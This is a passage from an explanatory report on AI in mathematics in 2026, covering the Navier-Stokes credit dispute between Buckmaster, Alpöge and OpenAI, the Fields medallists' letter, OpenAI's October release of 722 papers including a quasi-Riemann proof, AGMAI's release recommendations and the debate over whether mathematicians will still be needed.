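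Bubeck and a colleague spoke with Buckmaster twice on 6 September and reached no agreement. Late on 7 September Buckmaster posted the pair's papers with his statement and apologised that the Euler paper was "AI slop". OpenAI released its own proof the next day.

### Buckmaster's allegations and OpenAI's answers

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* gives Buckmaster's account of the calls. He says OpenAI offered to let him write up the Navier-Stokes result as sole author, with an acknowledgement that its model had solved the problem. When he declined and said he might go public, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

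| Question | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start? | Information about their work had reached it. | It heard that two prize problems had been solved, and realised later whom the rumour was about. | Agreed that a rumour came first. Unknown how much detail came with it. |
| Why did it use a force? | Hardly anyone else was trying this, so the choice looked suspicious. | It gave different groups of agents all four versions of the problem. | Disputed. |
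| How much did people steer the agents? | OpenAI at first told them there had been very little human input. | Its staff chose the problems, moved agents and passed ideas between groups. | Agreed that people steered. |
| Did their Codex drafts help OpenAI? | They do not know. | Nobody looked at the drafts, and Buckmaster's recent prompts cannot have influenced the system. | Agreed that the drafts went into Codex. The rest is unknown to outsiders. |
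| Did Bubeck want Alpöge left out? | Yes, he said so twice, because Alpöge works at Anthropic. | Bubeck called the allegations against him false and said he had followed academic norms. | Disputed. |

Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge claims that anyone at OpenAI read their data. Buckmaster wrote that he had put all their drafts into Codex and asked OpenAI whether the new model was trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he added. After the announcement, he asked more sharply on social media whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to try to scoop the customer.

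OpenAI first said publicly that it had accessed "no specific user data" but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

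Those two months cover the August breakthrough but not the earlier, slower part of the project, and the denial did not mention Alpöge's prompts. Only OpenAI's training records could settle the matter. The type of account also matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what enterprise customers enter, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

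Comparing the two proofs does little to settle the dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science. Bubeck granted at a press briefing that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's. Alpöge thought it looked closer to another, unpublished Euler proof by him and Buckmaster. But both teams built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers had been public for years, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The proofs would therefore resemble each other even if no draft had leaked. OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem without a force, which counts in the company's favour because Buckmaster and Alpöge had published only the easier version with a force.

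A second, similar allegation is harder to assess. Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun proved a theorem in 2019 that was essential to OpenAI's non-sofic group. According to a LinkedIn post cited by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, they believe that OpenAI's model absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about the problem. This account is third-hand, and the paper Thom co-wrote in October still credits OpenAI with the first proof.

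The two sides disagree less about priority than the tone of the dispute suggests. OpenAI concedes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force, and nobody other than OpenAI had published a solution to Navier-Stokes. Much of the credit belongs to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. If Buckmaster describes the offer of sole authorship correctly, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's objection in August to claiming human authorship for an AI proof. Readers would have learned where the proof came from in an acknowledgement, but Buckmaster had not even seen the proof.

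### The mathematical societies and the Clay prize

The American Mathematical Society responded on the day of the announcement in a post on X, which the technology site Stuff reproduced. The society called the news "a milestone advance in human knowledge" and began its account with Navier, Stokes and Jean Leray, who proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense. It described the result as "progress on resolving" the problem, which is slightly more cautious than OpenAI's wording.

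Two days later, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society congratulated OpenAI but traced the strategy to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, all of whom OpenAI's paper cites. The society also worried that OpenAI had used an internal model unavailable to other researchers. Buckmaster had paid for his AI tools out of research funds, and no grant in pure mathematics would have covered a run like OpenAI's.

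OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. According to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026), the Clay Institute requires a solution to survive at least two years of independent scrutiny. The institute therefore cannot award the prize for this proof before late 2028. Its rules also require general acceptance among mathematicians and publication in a recognised outlet, which excludes a company's website.

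The institute wrote its prize rules for human authors, and they do not settle who should receive the money when AI agents find a proof. The rules also allow the institute's advisers to recommend naming someone in the citation, or including them in the award, if a solution depends crucially on ideas that person published earlier. The institute could therefore honour Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa even if it decided that OpenAI's agents had done the rest.

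A separate difficulty is whether C and D are the right target. Most experts state the problem without an external force and had assumed that the force made no important difference. Some could reasonably feel that OpenAI had solved the problem as officially stated but not the one they had in mind.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a joint letter about AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, explained in his introduction to it, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), that the letter came out of a week of discussion. He regretted that there had been no time to consult colleagues as widely as the Leiden group had. A week after publication, the letter had more than 7,000 signatures.

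The medallists argue that solved problems become a less reliable measure of understanding when people aim at them directly. They have long served as a measure because solving a famous problem usually took a new idea, which colleagues then worked into a form that students could learn. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a summary of the letter by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, AI companies now use solved problems as a benchmark for their models. The companies can raise the score without any of the later work that makes a new idea teachable. The medallists wrote that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

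They also objected that companies had announced some solutions too hastily, without allowing time to write them up properly, identify what was new and cite the people whose work they used. This had led to serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. The medallists were also worried about students, who are given exercises and research problems largely so that they learn by struggling with them. They want the companies to stop treating open problems as trophies in a race and to publish each result together with its explanation and sources.

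Tao's signature attracted attention because he had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". On 3 September, before anyone outside the two teams knew of the proofs, Tao had used Navier-Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could damage a field. He compared open problems from before AI to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive contamination and which nobody can make any more. He wrote that it might become necessary to declare some classes of problems off-limits to automated solvers.

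Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the Leiden Declaration, did not sign this letter either. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and, by taking differences of cubes and then differences of those differences, discovered a fact about polynomials that he later understood much better for having found it himself. But he objects to ranking understanding above solving problems. While some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, he is one of those who want to understand things in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell that group that their temperament was wrong.

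Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was much less sympathetic. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already live with proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that it may take many people to interpret what an AI produces. He answers the complaint that AI proofs are hard to read, but not the complaint about haste. Interpreting a proof collectively also takes time, and people must still want to do it after the prize problem has been solved.

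The Navier-Stokes case does not fully fit the letter. Two people had already found and published the new idea, the cascade of ripples, but had received rather little attention for it. The race brought them more recognition in a week than in the previous five years. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "but I'm very happy for him [Buckmaster]."

### The November proof without a force

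On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up with no external force. They had again relied heavily on AI, and the proof came with a Lean formalisation. The loophole was in the official problem, which allows a force in statements C and D, although Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, attributes it to OpenAI's proof. The new proof shows that statement A is false and gives a second proof of C, because a force of zero is smooth.

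Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that experts had expected might work. It begins with a flow that is approximately "discretely self-similar", meaning that its central pattern keeps recurring at a smaller scale. Suppose that each copy is half the size of the last and moves twice as fast. It then lasts a quarter as long, so if the first copy takes one second, the infinitely many copies together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed has grown without bound. The energy stays finite because each copy has an eighth of the volume of the one before and four times the energy per unit of volume, and therefore half the energy.

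A computer can find such a flow only approximately, so the second half of the proof shows that there is an exact solution close to the approximate one. The same kind of reasoning works for the square root of 2. A calculator gives 1.414, whose square is slightly below 2, while the square of 1.415 is slightly above 2, so an exact root must lie between 1.414 and 1.415. The estimates for a fluid are much harder, but they serve the same purpose.

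Tao found the paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thought it still needed a professionally written version. On the same day, the pair and Matei Coiculescu published a more polished proof for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI had reported solving that problem in September, so the new paper mainly contributed a proof that people can read.

The November result gives Buckmaster and Alpöge priority for the version of Navier-Stokes that most specialists care about, while OpenAI keeps priority for C and D. If the Clay Institute ever considers an award, it will have to weigh two solutions by different methods, the later of which is stronger. The September dispute is no closer to resolution, because the November proof cannot show what OpenAI's model was trained on or what Bubeck said on the telephone. It does weaken any suspicion that the pair were complaining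 about losing priority for a proof they could never have completed.

### Do researchers now have reason to keep quiet?

Two days after the announcement, the economist Dean Baker compared OpenAI to somebody who attends a colleague's seminar, adds the last step or two and publishes the result as their own (*AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did*, 2026). In a normal department, the listener would tell the speaker how to complete the work, and the speaker would finish the paper and acknowledge the listener or perhaps add them as a second author. If AI companies ignore this custom, Baker expects researchers to show unfinished work only to a few people they trust.

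His comparison assumes that OpenAI had received the pair's ideas, which the company denies. Willison's version of the argument does not need this assumption. He notes that in computer security, a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it, because anyone can set agents to look for it. The rumours of early September were wrong about both the company and the problem, yet OpenAI still spent millions of dollars within days. By Gowers's measure of difficulty, "Somebody has just solved this" is a very short hint, but a company can use it to decide where to spend its money.

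Famous problems are the obvious targets, but lesser-known ones may also be at risk. A doctoral student, for example, might have reduced her thesis problem to one missing lemma. If she mentions the lemma in a seminar, anyone in the room can give it to an AI model that evening and, with luck, get a proof for a few dollars. If she says nothing, nobody can warn her that the lemma is false or has already been proved. Human competitors could always have taken her lemma, but they would have needed weeks or months to prove it, and she would have had a head start.

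Much of mathematics depends on people taking this risk. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Tao organised an open online project, called Polymath, in which dozens of people posted partial improvements as they found them. Their work, combined with a new idea from James Maynard, reduced the bound to 246. In September 2026 Tao imagined the same history with today's AI companies in it, where Zhang stays an adjunct lecturer and Maynard leaves the field.

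One reply is that silence did not protect Buckmaster and Alpöge, since news of their result got out even though they had not announced it or given public talks about it. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and found that every version led back to OpenAI employees, none of whom could name a source outside the company. To be safe, the pair would have had to hide from their colleagues that they had a result at all, which is a lot to ask of people who work alongside each other and share students.

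Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by contrast, published each step as they completed it. This allowed others to finish the proof, but nearly everyone involved then credited the pair with the main idea. Because a preprint has a date on it, unlike a conversation, the sensible response to faster competition for most researchers may be to publish sooner and to post a preprint before giving a talk. But publishing sooner lowers the quality of papers. Buckmaster had to release a paper he was ashamed of, and Tao had warned in August that badly written papers could come to make up 90% of the literature.

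The rumour may have made little difference. OpenAI had a much stronger model and was bound to test it on famous problems soon. Alex Gerko, who runs the trading firm XTX Markets and pays for a prize in AI mathematics, thought that the same result was only a few months away on ordinary hardware. A Caltech group announced progress on the Euler equations without a force within three hours of Buckmaster's post. If Gerko is right, keeping quiet would have gained the pair a few months at most. The threat to a five-year project would then be the speed of the machines, and talking about the project would add only a little to it.

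Companies could also behave differently. If Buckmaster's dates are correct, a mathematician at OpenAI knew two days before the agents finished that the rumour was probably about Buckmaster. The mathematician did ask for details to avoid competing, and offered computing power, but OpenAI could have paused the run or agreed to publish second. A general rule of this kind would be difficult to write, because mathematicians have never had the right to reserve a problem, and people would soon claim problems on which they had made no progress. A short delay would be harder to abuse if it were available only to someone who can show an independent referee a substantial partial result.

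For now, the prediction that mathematicians will stop talking rests largely on this one well-documented case. People within a few weeks of solving a famous problem have the strongest reason to be careful, because they have the most to lose and a company has the most publicity to gain. They also have reason to watch which AI tools they use and on what terms, whatever legal protection their drafts may have. Most other mathematicians still gain more from a colleague who spots a mistake than they risk from one who passes on a rumour, at least while companies have to choose which problems are worth the cost.

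## October 2026: OpenAI publishes 372 results, including the quasi-Riemann proof

OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and on 6 October it published 722 papers on the 372 where the model had made progress. A month earlier, the same model had used about 10,000 agents to solve Navier-Stokes. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the new results took one agent and a single prompt.

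### The release in numbers

OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 156 (42%) have a complete Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the results are counterexamples and that most of the rest are general proofs. In May, Timothy Gowers had taken some comfort that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof.

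Many of the problems are famous. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. A third gives a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier method. The last two are in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a reader's guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers 103 of the problems.

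According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues put the cost per result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The average covers only the successes. If each failed attempt cost the same, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than Willison's estimate for the Navier-Stokes proof alone. OpenAI says the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from the standard procedure, and it probably took far more computing than the average result.

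On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument of one paper, and the other two relied on the same construction. One of the three was about a case of the Hodge conjecture, but not the one in the Financial Times article. Within days OpenAI had also revised fourteen other papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, gives the same totals and adds that about half of the papers were unverified when they came out.

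In the first few days, when hardly anyone had read most of the 722 papers, people found mistakes in 17, or about 2%. That would be a good record for any group of human authors, but it leaves out mistakes nobody had noticed yet. The papers also depend on one another, so a mistake in one can affect others. The proof about equations in fractions, for example, relies on two other papers from the same release, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed either.

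### The zeros of the zeta function

The quasi-Riemann paper is 199 pages long and concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that multiplying together one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p gives the same function. This works because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians can therefore study the primes by studying the function. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers in 1859 and asked where it equals zero. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all the zeros lie in the vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1.

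These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. Suppose you go through the numbers up to x and add log p every time you meet a prime p or a power of p. The total is close to x, and apart from some small terms the difference is a sum over the zeros:

total = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ.

A zero ρ = β + iγ contributes a wave whose height is x^β divided by the size of ρ. The imaginary part γ sets how fast the wave oscillates, and the real part β sets how fast it grows. A single zero with real part 0.99 would eventually make the primes bunch up and thin out far more than all the zeros with real part 1/2 combined.

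The zeros are symmetric about the middle of the strip, so if there is one with real part 0.9, there is another with real part 0.1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part exactly 1/2, which is the best possible case. OpenAI's theorem is that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

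There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below x = 10²⁴, and the standard estimate of their number is the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new theorem bounds the error of this estimate by (10²⁴)^(7/8) = 10²¹, or about 5% of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis would bound it by (10²⁴)^(1/2) = 10¹², or about one prime in 18 billion. Mathematicians have computed the exact number, and the estimate is off by only 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

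So the theorem does not help anyone count primes of that size. For all larger x, it guarantees that the estimate gains one more correct digit each time x grows by a factor of 10⁸. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, a factor of 100 would be enough.

### Why nobody had cleared a strip of fixed width

Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that no zero lies on the right-hand edge of the strip, where the real part is 1. Their argument also shows that zeros stay slightly away from the edge. The complex numbers p^(it), one for each prime p, all have size 1. If there were a zero extremely close to 1 + it, most of these numbers would have to point roughly towards −1. Their squares, p^(2it), would then point towards +1, which would make the zeta function enormous near 1 + 2it. But the function cannot be larger than about log t there, so the zero's distance from the edge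 must be at least some constant divided by log t.

This margin shrinks toward zero higher up the strip, because log t grows without limit. At a height of 10¹⁰⁰, even the improved versions of the argument rule out zeros only in a margin about 0.001 wide. Computers have checked the zeros up to a great height, but there are infinitely many above it. Other theorems limit how many zeros can be far from the middle but don't exclude them all. Before October, it was still possible that zeros came ever closer to the edge at greater heights. The new theorem rules out zeros in a margin 0.125 wide at every height.

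### How the proof works

Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, summarised the argument four days after the release. The proof uses numbers of the form a + bω, where a and b are whole numbers and ω is a complex cube root of 1. These numbers form a triangular grid in the plane. They have their own primes and their own family of functions related to the zeta function, called Hecke L-functions. One function in the family is the ordinary zeta function multiplied by another function, and every nontrivial zero of zeta is also one of its zeros. The proof shows that no function in the family has a zero to the right of 7/8, so zeta has none there either.

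It does this by estimating in two ways an average of the coefficients of the cubic theta function, a highly symmetric function that belongs to this number system. The average depends on a size Z that you can make as large as you like.

- The symmetry of the theta function implies that the average is never much larger than Z^(3/16).
- Poisson summation, a standard way of exchanging one sum for another, turns the same average into a main term plus many leftover terms. The main term contains 1/L, where L is a member of the family. Wherever L is zero, 1/L is infinite, and a zero with real part β would push the average up to about Z^(β − 11/16) for some arbitrarily large Z.

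Both can be true only if β − 11/16 is at most 3/16, which means that β is at most 14/16, or 7/8.

Most of the 199 pages deal with the leftover terms, because these contain other members of the family, which might have zeros far to the right. Such a zero would force two sums to be large at the same time, and the proof shows that this can happen for only a few members. The proof also needs a weaker bound to start from, so a first round with a simpler average shows that no zero has a real part above 11/12. The second round uses this bound to control the leftover terms and inserts extra primes into the average. If the product of these primes has size Z^ℓ, the bound falls to 11/12 − ℓ/4. OpenAI's paper takes ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8.

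### Number theorists take the proof apart

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October, less than two weeks after the release, that experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. They included Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had developed some of the techniques it uses.

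Unusually, the experts could read the paper to learn why the theorem is true without worrying much about whether it is, because the proof had been checked in Lean and somebody outside OpenAI had repeated the check. The formal statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so a specialist can quickly confirm that it states the right theorem. However, according to Liu, the formalisation leaves out the applications that come after the main theorem.

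Mathematicians had long expected that a result like this would need new concepts, but the experts found none in the proof. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who rated the theorem very highly as a partial result and said nobody had expected it to be proved before the full Riemann hypothesis. The originality seems to lie in combining known ideas, and in trying the combination on a problem where specialists had no reason to expect it to be enough.

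Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the result the most important achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin". "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in the article that The Straits Times carried. Radziwiłł explained that most of the known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof removed that assumption from a good number of them, perhaps with slightly worse constants. There was little practical benefit. For instance, one fast test of whether a number is prime no longer needs random choices, but the random version was already quick and reliable.

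The follow-up papers differ a lot in how much they add. Liu kept OpenAI's strategy, made ℓ very slightly larger than 1/6 and lowered the bound from 0.875 to about 0.874957. He also proved that no other choice of parameters does better with the same estimates, which is useful because it saves others from adjusting the parameters further. A few days later Sang (2026), in *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, improved one of the estimates and lowered the bound to 0.8748867. Both gains are tiny. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke $L$-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the result to other number systems. Two researchers at the company Axiom Math did so too, and published a Lean formalisation with their report.

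Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb{Q}(i)$*, proved a weaker result so that the proof would be shorter and easier to read. He replaced the triangular grid with the square grid of numbers a + bi and used an estimate from another paper instead of deriving one. He got a bound of 599/600, which rules out zeros in a strip only 1/600 wide. At x = 10²⁴ the corresponding error bound is about 9 × 10²³, far more than the number of primes up to x. But the strip has a fixed width, and getting a fixed width was the whole difficulty before October.

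*A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) uses OpenAI's 7/8 theorem to lower the best upper bound on the constant from 0.2 to 0.13963. The constant is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Its author reports examining neither the proof of the theorem nor the formalisation. The paper states the theorem as an explicit assumption, so the new result stays correct even if OpenAI's turns out to be wrong. This is a sensible way to build on a paper nobody has time to check, but the proof still needs to be checked.

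The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November made all of these numerical bounds for the zeta function obsolete within about six weeks, but what people had learned in October about how the theta function controls zeros still holds.

### What AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI did

OpenAI had taken advice before the release. On 21 September it announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its model had solved more than 100 open problems and that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. After the Fields medallists' letter, OpenAI had approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They preferred an independent group, so they set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and invited others to join. Its nine members include Gowers, Ulrike Tillmann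 and Melanie Matchett Wood.

Some mathematicians suspected that the group was a front for OpenAI. Martin Hairer, another of the nine, replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that the members receive no money and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from a duty of confidentiality. They also have no power over the company.

The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI 2026), which begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. On Mastodon, the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) liked this opening and the suggestion that the companies would help more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

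The rest of the document is for companies that go ahead anyway. It says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. For results that nobody understands yet, AGMAI made a list of requests. OpenAI released its papers a week later.

| | AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently. | Came with a protocol for citations. OpenAI promised to improve them in future releases. |
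| Exposition | Have a model rewrite each proof as a normal paper with a friendly introduction. | OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases. |
| Place of publication | Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes. | Went into OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a record of changes. The company was still looking at alternatives run by the community. |
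| Prompts and reasoning | Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result. | Included prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for the computing. |
| Failed attempts | Explain how the company chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. | Included the total number of problems attempted, about 4,000. |
| Lean | Formalise as much as possible, and state clearly what has not been formalised. | Included complete certificates for 42% of the problems and a warning that some of the other results "could have issues". |
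| Support | Pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing nonprofit institutions. | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow. |

OpenAI did reasonably well on Lean formalisation, given that AGMAI had said it should not delay a release unacceptably. Publishing the results in its own repository has mattered little so far, and OpenAI recorded the three withdrawals openly. But a company could also close its repository, which would leave papers that cite it with dead references.

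The model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, as Leech and colleagues point out. A doctoral student choosing a topic would learn more from a list of the failures than from these percentages, because the list would show what the model is bad at. Only ten results come with their prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had with the other 362. A prompt may contain only the problem, or also a hint that made it easy.

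The promises about citations and exposition are the least satisfactory part. OpenAI had already been in a public quarrel about missing citations in August. AGMAI had also anticipated the excuse that models cannot write or cite as well as a good mathematician. It answered that a company must still do its best with the models it has, and should not leave the exposition and citations to mathematicians.

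### Who does the reading?

The author of an ordinary paper can answer referees' questions. The October papers name only OpenAI as author. Nobody travels to give talks about them, and in most cases nobody at the company could explain them in detail. To check a paper that has no Lean certificate, other mathematicians have to work through it themselves, unpaid. When a paper does have a certificate, they still have to work out why the result is true.

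If a specialist needed forty hours to read each of these papers carefully, which is optimistic for a long one, reading all 722 would take one person nearly 29,000 hours, or about seventeen years of full-time work. The model's successful attempts took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, and many copies could do that work at the same time.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of fifty years of work on a class of geometric shapes, makes the complaint more angrily. It describes OpenAI as a private company with no obligation to academic rigour, and says it "literally dumped" the papers on the field without formalising them all, let alone checking them. It reports that some mathematicians now call the release the "Mathpocalypse". AGMAI made much the same point in economic terms, objecting to companies that use mathematical results as marketing and ignore the costs to everyone else.

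Mathematicians can ignore the release, as most of them ignore most of what appears on arXiv, but this is hard for anyone who works on one of the 372 problems. Before publishing anything related, they have to find out what OpenAI's paper proves, whether it is right, and whether their own work is still new. Referees have a similar problem when a submission relies on one of the October results. They can check that result themselves, take it on trust, or insist that the author state it as an assumption, as the paper on the de Bruijn–Newman constant does.

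Volunteers soon began to sort the material. Fortnow's guide marks which results have a Lean formalisation. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University went through 38 of the 372 groups of papers looking for lemmas, constructions and inequalities that others could use. Xie lists these with their predecessors in the literature in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), but does not vouch for the proofs or for who was first. The list is helpful, but it covers only about a tenth of the release, and much work remains.

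Readers were bound to concentrate on the famous results. Within days, several of the best-qualified people were working on the quasi-Riemann proof, because they had wanted the theorem for decades and the proof used their own methods. A minor result about an obscure class of graphs might wait years for its first careful reader, whereas a similar paper by a human mathematician has at least been read carefully by its author.

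### Would it have been worse to withhold the results?

OpenAI has responded to such complaints by saying that it wants the results to help other people make progress. Besides the workshops and conferences, it says it is working on releasing the model itself so that scientists can use it directly. It also says it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for science, which amounts to declining AGMAI's first request. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

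Workshops would support some of the reading, but mastering a long proof takes much more than a week at a conference. It also matters who chooses the topics. AGMAI wants mathematicians to direct the development of human understanding, even when a company has produced the results. OpenAI's promise of events about "major results produced by AI" does not settle who will decide which results are major.

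The case against withholding is still strong, and AGMAI accepts it. Its first principle is that a company with significant results should release them responsibly as soon as possible. The harm of withholding was already visible in the two weeks after 21 September, when mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but not which ones. Anybody working on a well-known problem had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it. Had the company kept the results secret, people would have gone on spending years on problems that its employees and their friends knew were solved. The follow-up work on the zeta function would not have happened, and outsiders could not have found any mistakes.

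OpenAI could have published a list of the solved problems immediately and released the papers in batches as they were ready. This would have spared people the wasted effort, but they would have had to trust the company about results they could not inspect. Some of those results would have been wrong, as the three withdrawals show. Every rival would also have learned from the list which problems were within reach.

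A better alternative was to publish all the results together after doing more work on them. AGMAI wanted the company's models to search the literature for each result and rewrite each proof. Going by the estimate of Leech and colleagues, this would have cost between $37,000 and $372,000 for the whole release if it had taken as much computing as finding the proofs. That is a small sum for a business that spent millions of dollars on Navier-Stokes in a few days. The results would have been imperfect and might have come out a week or two later, but the company would have done work that it left to several hundred specialists.

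Mathematicians would still have to do most of the reading, for which they now get little recognition. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications to discuss what to do. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes, and that the field create curated collections of results and new forms of publication that make room for exposition. It suggests that departments start with how they review and hire people. It also says that many of these changes may temporarily give faculty even more work.

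## Autumn 2026: will mathematicians still be needed?

On 29 October, a week after the Harvard summit, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a meeting on AI and mathematics in London. More than 300 people attended, according to the society's summary, part of which appears in Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026). Over 750 followed online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Ben Green, who convened the meeting with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

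The society had been under some pressure to act. In September, 42 of its fellows and foreign members had asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency", and Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that a conference was what they had in mind. At the meeting Timothy Gowers asked the question that many had come to discuss: "What should we do if AI no longer needs mathematicians?" The quotation is from Ball (2026), in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*

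### The argument for redundancy

The argument that universities will stop needing mathematicians has three premises:

1. Universities hire and promote mathematicians for proving new theorems.
2. AI now proves new theorems faster and more cheaply than mathematicians do.
3. An employer who can get the same product faster and more cheaply from a machine has less reason to employ people.

Hardly anyone disputes that careers depend on theorems. Harvard CMSA says theorem production has been the main measure of mathematical achievement for decades. Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months before July, a result like the Jacobian counterexample would have been enough to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job, which normally leads to a permanent post.

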